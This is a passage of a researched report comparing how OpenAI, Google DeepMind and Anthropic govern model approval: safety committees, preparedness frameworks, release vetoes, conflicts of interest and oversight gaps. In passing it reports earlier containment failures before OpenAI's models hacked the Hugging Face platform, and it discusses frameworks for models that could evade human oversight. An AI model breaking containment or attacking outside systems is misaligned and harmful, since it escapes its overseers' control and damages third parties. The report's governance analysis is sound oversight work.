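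Christiano has a different kind of tie to OpenAI, having led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021. The Foundation's announcement doesn't cover whether he kept any financial interest from those years. In his government role, he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He is unlikely to approve OpenAI's decisions without scrutiny. In his statement on joining, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and he didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable.

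Three of the five members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, are also directors of the company. Company directors would ordinarily have to weigh shareholders' interests too, but under the agreements they may consider only OpenAI's mission on "safety and security issues." That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The three therefore have the same duty on these issues on both boards, and could not properly defend an early launch by pointing to the revenue.

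But first someone has to decide whether an issue is about safety. Suppose managers want to cut two weeks of testing so that a model is ready for a product event. The directors must ignore the event's commercial value if this is a safety issue, but can consider it if this is a scheduling issue. OpenAI hasn't explained publicly where it draws the line. Kolter told O'Brien that his remit covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues," from bioweapons to the effect of chatbots on people's mental health.

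Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give this training, so directors learn partly from a company employee when to set aside the company's interests.

### How a model gets approved

The Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the framework's High threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might do this. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive," which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies.

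If the Safety Advisory Group concludes that a model has crossed a capability threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. It is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

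Altman or his designee then makes the decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group has no ability to "filibuster," so leadership doesn't have to wait for it. The group can't block a launch, but it settles some questions that affect the outcome. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to disaster, and it decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear.

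The Safety and Security Committee ranks above leadership. Under the framework, it has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The board can reverse a decision if necessary, but under these rules a launch goes ahead unless the directors step in.

OpenAI may have a third body with a role in safety. Korbak and colleagues addressed their October 2026 letter to a "Mission Advisory Council" as well as to the committee and the advisory group, and described all three as having oversight responsibility for safety. OpenAI's two frameworks and the California memorandum don't mention the council. The memorandum does mention a Mission & Strategy Committee of the nonprofit's board, but the similar names are the only link between the two. It is still unclear who sits on the council and whether it can stop anything.

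### How far the committee's veto reaches

The October 2025 agreements describe a stronger committee than the Preparedness Framework does. The California memorandum required the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds that would normally permit release. This lets it act on dangers outside the framework, such as by stopping the launch of a chatbot that seems likely to harm its users' mental health.

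With an ordinary approval right, a launch waits until the reviewer says yes. OpenAI's version may be weaker, because the memorandum describes it as "consistent with current practice," and the practice before the restructuring was an authority to delay releases, which the committee had shared with the full board since September 2024. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had, such as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." He also used the word "request" in court in May 2026, when he testified that the committee had formally requested two delays. Whether the committee has a veto or only a right to ask makes little difference unless the company refuses a request.

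It is also unclear how early the committee can intervene. Its remit covers "model development and deployment" at the nonprofit and the companies the nonprofit controls, which is broad enough to include a training run or internal use. But its explicit power to halt applies only to releases. The committee could refuse a dangerous training run before it starts, as a biosafety committee can refuse an experiment, only if its approval right extends to training.

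The contract would probably settle both questions. OpenAI had to give it and any material amendments promptly to California's attorney general, but did not have to publish them. Not For Private Gain could only presume that the approval right still existed.

### Information and staff

Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also gets the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they are given about safety. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman get the same material because they are directors of the company. The committee should therefore know whatever the company's board knows, but that board also relies on management. If managers don't tell the board about a worrying test, the agreements don't ensure that the committee finds out. The committee can demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for. Not For Private Gain couldn't establish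 whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026.

The advisory group receives the test reports directly and can seek independent expert opinions on them. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report a suspected breach of the framework through the company's procedure for raising concerns.

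The committee's members are part-time, so they need staff of their own. The California memorandum doesn't set aside any staff or budget for the committee, but the committee could get support through the nonprofit. The company must provide the nonprofit as a whole, free of charge, with the employees, technology and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, and nobody can end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent.

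Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had used this right to staff its oversight of the company. The nonprofit announced its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the hires it has announced work on grants and general operations. In September it still had no chief executive. The campaigners also cite the testimony of Taylor, who chairs both boards, in the Musk v. Altman trial. He said that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety." His remark fits the hiring record, but he was answering a question about staff for safety research, so it doesn't prove that the board has forgotten its oversight role.

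Borrowed employees would help the committee understand the evidence, but they would later return to the managers whose work they had examined. Outside experts don't have that problem. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that OpenAI brought in assessors from four organizations in November 2026, but they evaluated its models and safeguards and did not serve as the committee's staff.

### Who can overrule the reviewers or change the rules

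Altman can overrule the advisory group, and the board can overrule him. It is less clear whether the full board can overrule the committee, because the Preparedness Framework gives the board the power to reverse decisions, while the later agreements give the committee itself the power to halt releases. The board could presumably also amend the resolution that defines the committee's authority.

The nonprofit must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change, but the memorandum doesn't set a notice period or let the attorney general veto the change. OpenAI accepted stricter terms for moving its headquarters out of California. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a move, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review it. These stricter terms apply to a cut in the committee's powers only if the cut is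 part of a larger change, such as a change of control.

The committee also seems to have less say over the safety frameworks than OpenAI promised. In September 2024 the company said it would build an integrated safety framework, "approved by the Safety and Security Committee." Under the Preparedness Framework published seven months later, the advisory group recommends changes and leadership decides on them. The committee has its usual oversight role, but the framework doesn't require its approval for changes. The unpublished contract may require it.

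OpenAI wrote a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The two frameworks assign responsibilities differently and set different thresholds for how severe a disaster must be to count.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
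|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges capabilities and safeguards, then recommends | Its recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a risk |
| Final decision | Chief executive or designee | Not specified, but refers readers to the older framework |
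| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it considers it warranted and feasible | OpenAI may seek outside input |
| Changes | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides | Legal team runs the process and presents material updates to the committee |

The newer framework also has the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes. Material updates go to both these directors and the committee, and OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

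Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one, which is fair on some points. The older framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the newer one does not. The newer framework also defines the advisory group's job more vaguely. The two are closer on outside testing than the campaigners suggest, since even the older commitment applies only when OpenAI thinks the testing is warranted. The newer framework is also broader in some ways, covering much smaller disasters and adding the manipulation of public opinion to the list of risks.

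OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and says it includes practices beyond what the law requires, so OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the stronger rules. The campaigners' point about enforcement is more worrying. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own legally required framework, and OpenAI has designated the newer document as that framework. But the rules on who recommends and who decides are mostly in the Preparedness Framework. The newer document refers to them only for "additional detail," which may not be enough to make them enforceable.

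The Preparedness Framework is also out of date. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that the company hadn't updated it in 17 months. The framework still describes a single OpenAI board and omits the committee's power to require safeguards. OpenAI expected to revise it before any model reached the Critical level, but designated Astra as Critical without having done so. The company had announced on 18 August that it would update the framework and slow some training in the meantime. Until it does, finding out who can stop an OpenAI model requires both the current framework, which predates the restructuring, and a contract that isn't public.

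### What outsiders can see and enforce

California's attorney general has more power here than any other outsider. Disputes about the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's written consent. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The memorandum doesn't require such meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, whose members could best explain whether the arrangement works. It also gives the public no right to enforce it.

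The public sees much less than the attorney general does. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons for releasing a model with each major deployment, redacting what it considers necessary. The framework doesn't require it to publish what the advisory group recommended or whether the committee objected. In 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since directors may speak more frankly in private and a description of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. These reasons don't clearly justify keeping the contract that defines the committee's powers secret.

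The most detailed outside criticism comes from the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, who work at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode. They have opposed the restructuring from early on, and OpenAI served a subpoena on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at his home while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Their judgments are still fairly measured. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal. Calvin told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic," particularly if the committee could hire staff, and that Kolter seemed a good choice to lead it.

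A year later the group assessed each commitment. It rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony. It rated the company "potentially noncompliant" on three others: the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit the resources it needs, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. The group doubts the directors' independence because of their commercial ties, though it accepts that the board meets a narrow definition, since Altman is the only manager on it. The evidence on resources is mostly a lack of announcements, which OpenAI could rebut by naming the people who work for the committee. The evidence on the mission comes from safety failures such as the Hugging Face incident, which may show poor judgment but don't show that directors put profit first.

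OpenAI emphasizes the committee's authority and its members' expertise. The Foundation describes the committee as governing safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI," and Taylor expects Christiano's technical judgment to strengthen its work. The critics mostly accept that the committee has substantial formal powers, but they doubt that a few part-time directors with no known staff can use them well.

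OpenAI must also publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year. The first was due around late October 2026, and Not For Private Gain asked the company to use it to explain what counts as a safety decision, what resources the committee has, and when it has delayed a model. The memorandum doesn't require the report to mention the committee.

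## Google DeepMind's safety councils and launch review

OpenAI has published which of its reviewers outrank the others, though the contract behind that ranking is secret. Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, has more reviewing bodies but has published much less about how they relate to each other. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its Launch Review forum "approves model releases." The other bodies mostly advise, though in 2025 two of them could also approve plans for handling a dangerous model.

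### One forum that approves, three councils that mostly advise

The Launch Review forum handles new models. Google separately reviews products that use those models, through its ordinary launch systems, central risk experts and other forums. A new Gemini model would therefore go to Launch Review, while a Gemini feature in the Chrome browser would normally go through a product review. Google hasn't published who sits on the forum or whether one member's objection is enough to stop a release.

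The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) is an internal review group. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) named its co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its senior director of responsibility. It described the council as evaluating research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI Principles and advising the teams involved. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) gave the council a more active role, including reviewing safety assessments and implementing safeguards. The council may therefore have to judge whether safeguards it helped put in place are good enough, whereas a member of a biosafety committee would have to step aside from the review of a project they had worked on.

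Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. The council studies the risks of artificial general intelligence, recommends safety measures, and works with the RSC to review AGI projects.

The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and Alphabet directors, advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Its topics range from technical safety to "scientific moonshots," so it is probably too general to examine individual launches.

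Google's 2026 report doesn't mention the RSC or the AGI Safety Council when it describes governance forums, although Isaac and Larter had described the RSC as active two months earlier. The councils may supply evidence to Launch Review, or it may have taken over some of their work. The table shows what is publicly known about each body.

| Question | Launch Review forum | RSC | AGI Safety Council | AGI Futures Council |
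|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes members? | No public answer | No public answer | No public answer | No public answer |
| Are there outsiders, or rules on financial interests? | No outsiders or rules known | No outsiders or rules known | No outsiders or rules known | Alphabet directors, some of whom may not be employees; no rules known |
| What can it stop? | Model releases | Could approve response plans in 2025; current power unclear | Could approve response plans in 2025; current power unclear | Nothing, since it only advises |
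| What does it see, and has it its own staff? | Presumably test results and safety cases; staff unknown | Ethics and safety assessments; staff unknown | Analyses of AGI risk; staff unknown | No public answer |
| Who can overrule it? | No public answer | No public answer | No public answer | The board and management can ignore its advice |
| What does the public learn? | Reports on released models, but no votes or objections | General descriptions of its work | General descriptions of its work | A general description of its work |

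### What the approver has to decide

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) requires staff to assess a new model's dangerous capabilities, such as helping with serious cyberattacks, before its first external deployment. They run "early warning evaluations" to find out how close the model is to a Critical Capability Level, a threshold above which it could contribute to severe harm unless Google takes extra precautions. Some risks also have a lower threshold, a Tracked Capability Level, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

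If the model has reached the cyber threshold, staff develop safeguards and test whether attackers could get around them. They then assess the remaining risk and write a safety case. Before Google can deploy the model externally, an "appropriate governance function" has to find that risk acceptable. Launch Review is the most likely candidate because it approves releases, but Google hasn't confirmed this.

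The approver may consider whether another company's public model already has the same capability and weaker safeguards, in which case releasing Gemini would add less risk. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but a Risk Report that relies heavily on it needs approval from the company's board and trust. Google's framework doesn't provide for a more senior approver in such cases.

Later versions of a model don't automatically get another full assessment. Staff first judge whether the new version is materially more capable, and whether the change could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. This gives them a lot of influence, because the approver may never see a new case if they decide a full assessment isn't needed. Google can also skip the full assessment for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk.

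The approver's power over internal use depends on the type of danger. For a model that people could misuse, such as the one in this example, the review of safeguards covers only external deployment. Google considers background checks, access restrictions and similar controls sufficient to deal with misuse by its own staff. But for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research or evade human oversight, staff need approval before any "high-risk" internal deployment, such as using it to automate AI research or build internal security systems.

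None of this clearly gives the approver the power to stop training. Google must protect a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level against theft before developing it further. But Google can depart from its recommended level of security if it judges the existing protection adequate, for instance because that protection matches what other companies apply to similar models.

### Four versions of the rules on approval

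Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, and version 3.1 appears to be current. None of them names the body that approves a safety case.

| Version | Who approves | What needs approval | Pausing development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Not specified | No approval step specified | One option if safeguards aren't ready |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Three councils named as examples for response plans; an unnamed "corporate governance body" for safety cases | Response plans, and safety cases before general release | A response plan may include it |
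| 3.0 (September 2025) | An unnamed "governance function" | Safety cases before external deployment and, for models that accelerate AI research, large-scale internal deployment | Not mentioned |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | An unnamed "governance function" | Remaining risk before external deployment and, for research and misalignment risks, high-risk internal deployment | Not mentioned |

Under the first version, from Google DeepMind (2024), the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests, if a model became dangerous before the precautions were ready. The company was still exploring whether to alert outside bodies when a model reached a threshold.

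The second version came closest to naming the people in charge. Google DeepMind (2025) required a response plan for any model that triggered an early warning, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve it. The examples were the AGI Safety Council, the RSC and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company carried out the framework. But the list of bodies began with "such as" and joined the last two with "and/or," so Google could choose among them or use another body. A response plan also comes earlier than a safety case, because it covers what the company will do about a model that is still approaching a threshold.

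Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) no longer named the councils or explicitly mentioned the possibility of a pause. It also extended review to some internal use. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities could also be risky. Extending review was an improvement on version 2.0, under which a safety case needed approval only before general release.

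Version 3.1 changed the test for internal use from the scale of a deployment to its purpose. The new test covers a small team that lets a model work on Google's security systems, which the old "large-scale" test might have missed. It could also exempt a model that thousands of employees use for routine work, depending on how Google interprets "high-risk."

Google also added a three-sentence section on governance to version 3.1. It describes the company's internal governance as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute, objected in the post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the section omits who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment, and what happens when internal teams disagree. The researcher was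 not speaking for the institute.

The objection about blocking is slightly too strong when the framework is read with Google's 2026 report, because Launch Review can presumably block a release by withholding approval. The two documents don't resolve the objection about disagreement. If the cybersecurity testers thought the safeguards were too weak and the managers of the Gemini app thought they were fine, the forum might vote, its chair might decide, or the dispute might go to the head of Google DeepMind. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, specifies who decides in such a case.

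Google may use a general term because large companies reorganize often, and a framework that named a council would go out of date whenever Google renamed or merged it. But the general term also lets Google pick a different approver for each case without changing its rules, and it prevents outsiders from checking whether the right body approved a particular model.

### How close the reviewers are to the people who build Gemini

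The known leaders of the RSC and the AGI Safety Council are Google DeepMind executives and managers. Ibrahim's World Economic Forum profile, *Lila Ibrahim*, lists operations, governance and ethics, policy, communications, and personnel among her responsibilities, so she is well placed to get people and money for a problem the council finds. She also has to consider the organization's public image, which could make her more cautious about a risky launch or less willing to record an embarrassing objection.

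Managers at Google typically hold Alphabet shares. A delay to one Gemini model would probably affect their wealth less than a similar delay would affect the wealth of employee shareholders at OpenAI or Anthropic, because Alphabet also earns money from search, YouTube and cloud computing. Their careers, however, depend on the executives who want the launch.

Google changed those executives in August 2026. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had led Google DeepMind, would give up its daily management to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu is responsible both for developing the Gemini models and for the Gemini app, a product that depends on them. In his message to employees, Pichai stressed the need to "accelerate all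 this work." Neither his message nor Hassabis's mentioned the safety councils, and it isn't publicly clear whether Ibrahim and King still chair the RSC.

A second change affected the staff who produce evidence for reviewers. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September and into its global affairs organization, which also handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building.

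Google had argued for the opposite arrangement in 2024. It announced in a message titled *Building for our AI future* that responsible AI teams from its research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled."

The 2026 move could make the testers more independent in one way, since they no longer work for the executive whose models they test. But global affairs also has a reason to want reassuring results, because its staff have to defend Google to governments. The loss of access may matter more, because testers who hear about a new capability late can't warn Launch Review in time, whoever they report to. The complaints come from staff who opposed the move, and it is too early to know whether they were right. If King moved with the team, which Google hasn't announced, one of the RSC's co-chairs now reports to global affairs too.

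### Alphabet's directors and shareholders

Alphabet's board is the highest authority over all these bodies, but Google's framework gives it no specific role in launches. Unnamed "corporate governance bodies", which could include a board committee, review updates to the framework. Unlike the directors on OpenAI's safety committee, Alphabet's directors have no special duty to put a safety mission ahead of shareholders when they consider a model.

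Alphabet's audit and compliance committee traditionally oversaw the company's main risks. In 2025, as part of settling a shareholder lawsuit about antitrust, Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. The new committee would seem to be responsible for AI risk, but it covers everything from antitrust to privacy and so may not examine individual models. In the letter that opens Alphabet's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), board chair John Hennessy wrote that the board "works collaboratively and closely" with Pichai and his management team. Letters to shareholders are usually cordial, so this is weak evidence about what directors do when they disagree with management.

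Ordinary shareholders have little power to demand more. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes through a special class of shares with ten votes per share, so no shareholder proposal can pass if they both oppose it. A 2024 shareholder proposal to add AI oversight to the audit and compliance committee's charter failed.

The founders' control also makes it easy to underestimate other shareholders' support for such proposals. If the founders hold 51% of the votes and oppose a proposal that gets 20% of the total, the proposal has won about 41% of the votes they don't control (20 divided by 49). That much support would worry the board at most companies, but Alphabet's directors can ignore it as long as the founders are content, because the founders' votes also decide who sits on the board.

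The founders could in principle use their control to protect safety by backing a long delay that other investors opposed. But no published rule obliges them to, so outsiders would have to trust two people with large fortunes in Alphabet shares to do it.

### Earlier attempts at outside oversight

DeepMind's founders wanted stronger protection when they sold the company to Google in 2014, and as part of the deal Google agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee how it used DeepMind's technology. Google never published the board's membership, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the board was independent or even did much.

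The founders then spent years negotiating for more legal autonomy. One idea was a nonprofit-like structure that would have kept the most powerful AI out of a single company's control. A legally separate DeepMind with its own board might have been able to refuse a request from Google. The talks ended in 2021 without an agreement, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The combined unit now supplies the models for Google's most important products, which makes a separation much harder to imagine.

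Google also tried an advisory council of outsiders. In March 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice president of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, with experts in fields from mathematics and engineering to philosophy and foreign policy. The journalist Nick Statt reported that Google seemed to want people to see the council as "a kind of independent watchdog," and that facial recognition would be among its main subjects. Thousands of employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council in early April, little more than a week after announcing it.

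The council failed over who its members were, before it had reviewed anything. Its failure shows how little protection the outside members had, not that outsiders give bad advice. Google had created the council by announcement and could abolish it the same way, whereas a university that abolished its biosafety committee would risk losing its federal research money.

### The case for letting managers review

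Managers have advantages as reviewers. Legg has worked on AGI longer than most people who might be asked to check his judgment, and King helped write the public explanation of the framework that reviewers now apply. A part-time outsider would need a lot of help to notice that a test was too easy or that a safeguard covered the wrong threat.

Managers can also act early. Google DeepMind checks for material changes in capability when it finishes a round of post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour and skills. A reviewer inside the company can ask for a better safeguard at that point, when adding it may take a few days. An outside committee that meets monthly might not hear of the problem until the launch date is set, when everyone involved would have much more reason to resist a delay.

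This argument is stronger at Google than at a smaller developer. One team that looks for unexpected risks in Google's AI completed more than 350 testing exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and AI agents. A small panel of outsiders could not follow all that work. A council with members across the organization can notice when two teams have the same problem and tell both to fix it.

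Google uses outsiders to gather evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has worked with Google DeepMind to test its most capable models since November 2023. For Gemini 3, Google also obtained assessments from independent evaluators including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. It then published a report on why it considered the model safe to deploy, although it hasn't always published such reports at launch. These testers can find a danger that managers missed, but they don't vote on the release. Under the framework, Google decides when to involve them and what to show them.

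The advantages managers bring are good reasons to include them in a review, but weaker reasons to exclude all outsiders. A forum could keep its experts and add two outside members, as biosafety committees do. Those members could ask why a launch couldn't wait for another test, and object in writing if the answer was poor, without knowing as much about AGI as Legg does.

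## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike Google's framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy names the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer as its decision-makers. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, they make most of the decisions, and almost everyone else comments on those decisions, often after they are made. The policy also sets out what the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn about the decisions.

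### The officer's job and the co-founders who have held it

The officer's central duty is to approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model. The officer also checks major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy and makes sure that the work the policy requires gets enough resources. Staff can report suspected violations of the policy to the officer. The officer also proposes changes to the policy and makes judgment calls about what it means. Those calls matter a lot because the policy relies on words that need interpretation, such as "significantly" and "major".

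At least two of Anthropic's seven co-founders have been Responsible Scaling Officer. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer. The July 2026 policy doesn't name the officer, so it doesn't show whether Kaplan still has the job.

A co-founder has a large financial interest in the company. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83, the price at which Anthropic first sold shares to the public, that holding would be worth about $20 billion. If a delayed launch cut the share price by 1%, each co-founder would lose about $200 million on paper. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but each would still lose about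 $40 million on the shares they keep.

Kaplan has a second conflict of interest because he is also chief science officer, and presumably helps build the models that he approves as Responsible Scaling Officer. A biosafety committee would make a member in that position step aside.

Anthropic gives mostly general reasons for wanting its founders in charge. In its listing prospectus, it calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article reprinted by KSL. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes a filing in which the company lists among its advantages a culture where "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing." If that is true, the person who leads the science is a natural choice to judge the risks.

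A more practical argument is that a co-founder is hard to intimidate. Unlike Adelman, who was seeking tenure while he chaired Virginia Tech's biosafety committee, a co-founder with billions of dollars doesn't need anyone's approval for his next job. He can probably also move researchers onto a safety problem the same day. These advantages help an officer who already wants to object to a launch, but they don't remove his financial reasons for not wanting to.

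### A Risk Report from draft to approval

Each Risk Report has to describe Anthropic's models as they stood on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover every model available to the public on that date, and any model in internal use that Anthropic has found could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier Risk Reports, either through misalignment or by automating research. It must always include any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

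Staff who specialize in each threat assess the risks and write the draft. For each threat, they estimate how much risk remains after the company's safeguards. They must also say whether the benefits justify that risk, and why.

Anthropic then asks the drafters' colleagues to check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders too. The policy doesn't require the drafters to revise the report in response, but it does require that the internal criticism go to the chief executive and the officer along with the report, so the drafters can't simply leave out an awkward objection.

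Chief executive Dario Amodei and the officer then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and decide on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. The policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve, which would let the officer stop a plan that Amodei wants. But the officer is a member of staff, and nothing in the policy prevents Amodei from replacing them.

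Once they have approved the report, they promptly send it to the board and the trust, with their decision and the internal criticism. Directors and trustees can therefore see why the company carried on and whether its own experts had doubts. By then, though, most of the models in the report are already in use, and stopping might mean taking a product away from customers.

A launch between two Risk Reports goes through a shorter process. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. The officer has to approve the relevant decisions, but the policy doesn't require the same rounds of drafting and criticism, or require the company to notify the board and the trust each time. The trust gets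 regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards, so it may hear about an important launch anyway.

### When the board and the trust must approve

The exception for marginal risk gives the board and the trust the power to approve or reject a Risk Report. Suppose a report finds that AI models across the industry, including Anthropic's, could help a small group make a chemical weapon. Anthropic argues that it should continue anyway because a competitor's model offers the same help with weaker safeguards. If this argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the conclusion, and set out any benefits of continuing. It must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

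This argument needs a second opinion more than most, since competing companies could all use it at once to justify the same danger. But the officer interprets the policy, and so decides whether the argument played a major role. An officer who thought the rest of the evidence was good enough could keep the decision to two people, and trustees who disagreed would learn of it only when they received the report. The policy also doesn't cover what happens to a model already in use if the board or the trust refuses approval.

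Anthropic commits to delays in only a few situations, all of which depend on its competitors. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor at that level of capability can make such an argument and Anthropic's own precautions are worse than theirs. The company admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether these conditions apply.

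Anthropic can also pause voluntarily, as it did when it delayed a training run in late 2026. The board, as the company's highest authority, could presumably order a pause too. The policy doesn't give the trust a general power to order one.

### Who decided what under versions 1 and 2

Under version 1, from September 2023, the board had the more technical job of approving evaluations in advance. This was a useful protection, because directors who approve a test before anyone knows the result can't later choose an easier one that the model will pass. Anthropic dropped the requirement in version 2, in October 2024, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical.

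Under version 2, staff wrote a Capability Report arguing that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold. If it wasn't, they wrote a Safeguards Report on the precautions. The chief executive and the officer decided whether to accept these arguments, as they do now with Risk Reports. But before deploying a model, they had to share their decision with the board and the trust, which gave directors at least a short time to object. The current version requires them only to share an approved Risk Report with both promptly.

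Over three years, the board's ordinary role has shrunk from approving tests beforehand to receiving reports afterwards. The trust has gained some powers in the same period, all in 2026, including its vote on marginal risk.

### How staff can challenge a decision

An engineer who discovers that a team has started using a powerful model internally without the officer's approval can report this by name or anonymously. She can choose among recipients that include the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. The company must promptly investigate, correct any violation it confirms and document its findings. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company considers unfounded. If the company confirms a report and finds a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and may tell the public.

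If a complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one of the people who can receive it must be a board member, as Anthropic had already promised in its 2025 policy. But two of the directors, including the chief executive, are co-founders, and the policy doesn't exclude them as recipients. It also provides no equivalent route for complaints about the chief executive, although he and the officer make the biggest decisions jointly.

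In the policy, Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation if they report problems. It also rules out non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. In February 2026, Anthropic gave staff a way to ask informally about a possible violation, which may suit someone who isn't sure whether what they saw broke a rule.

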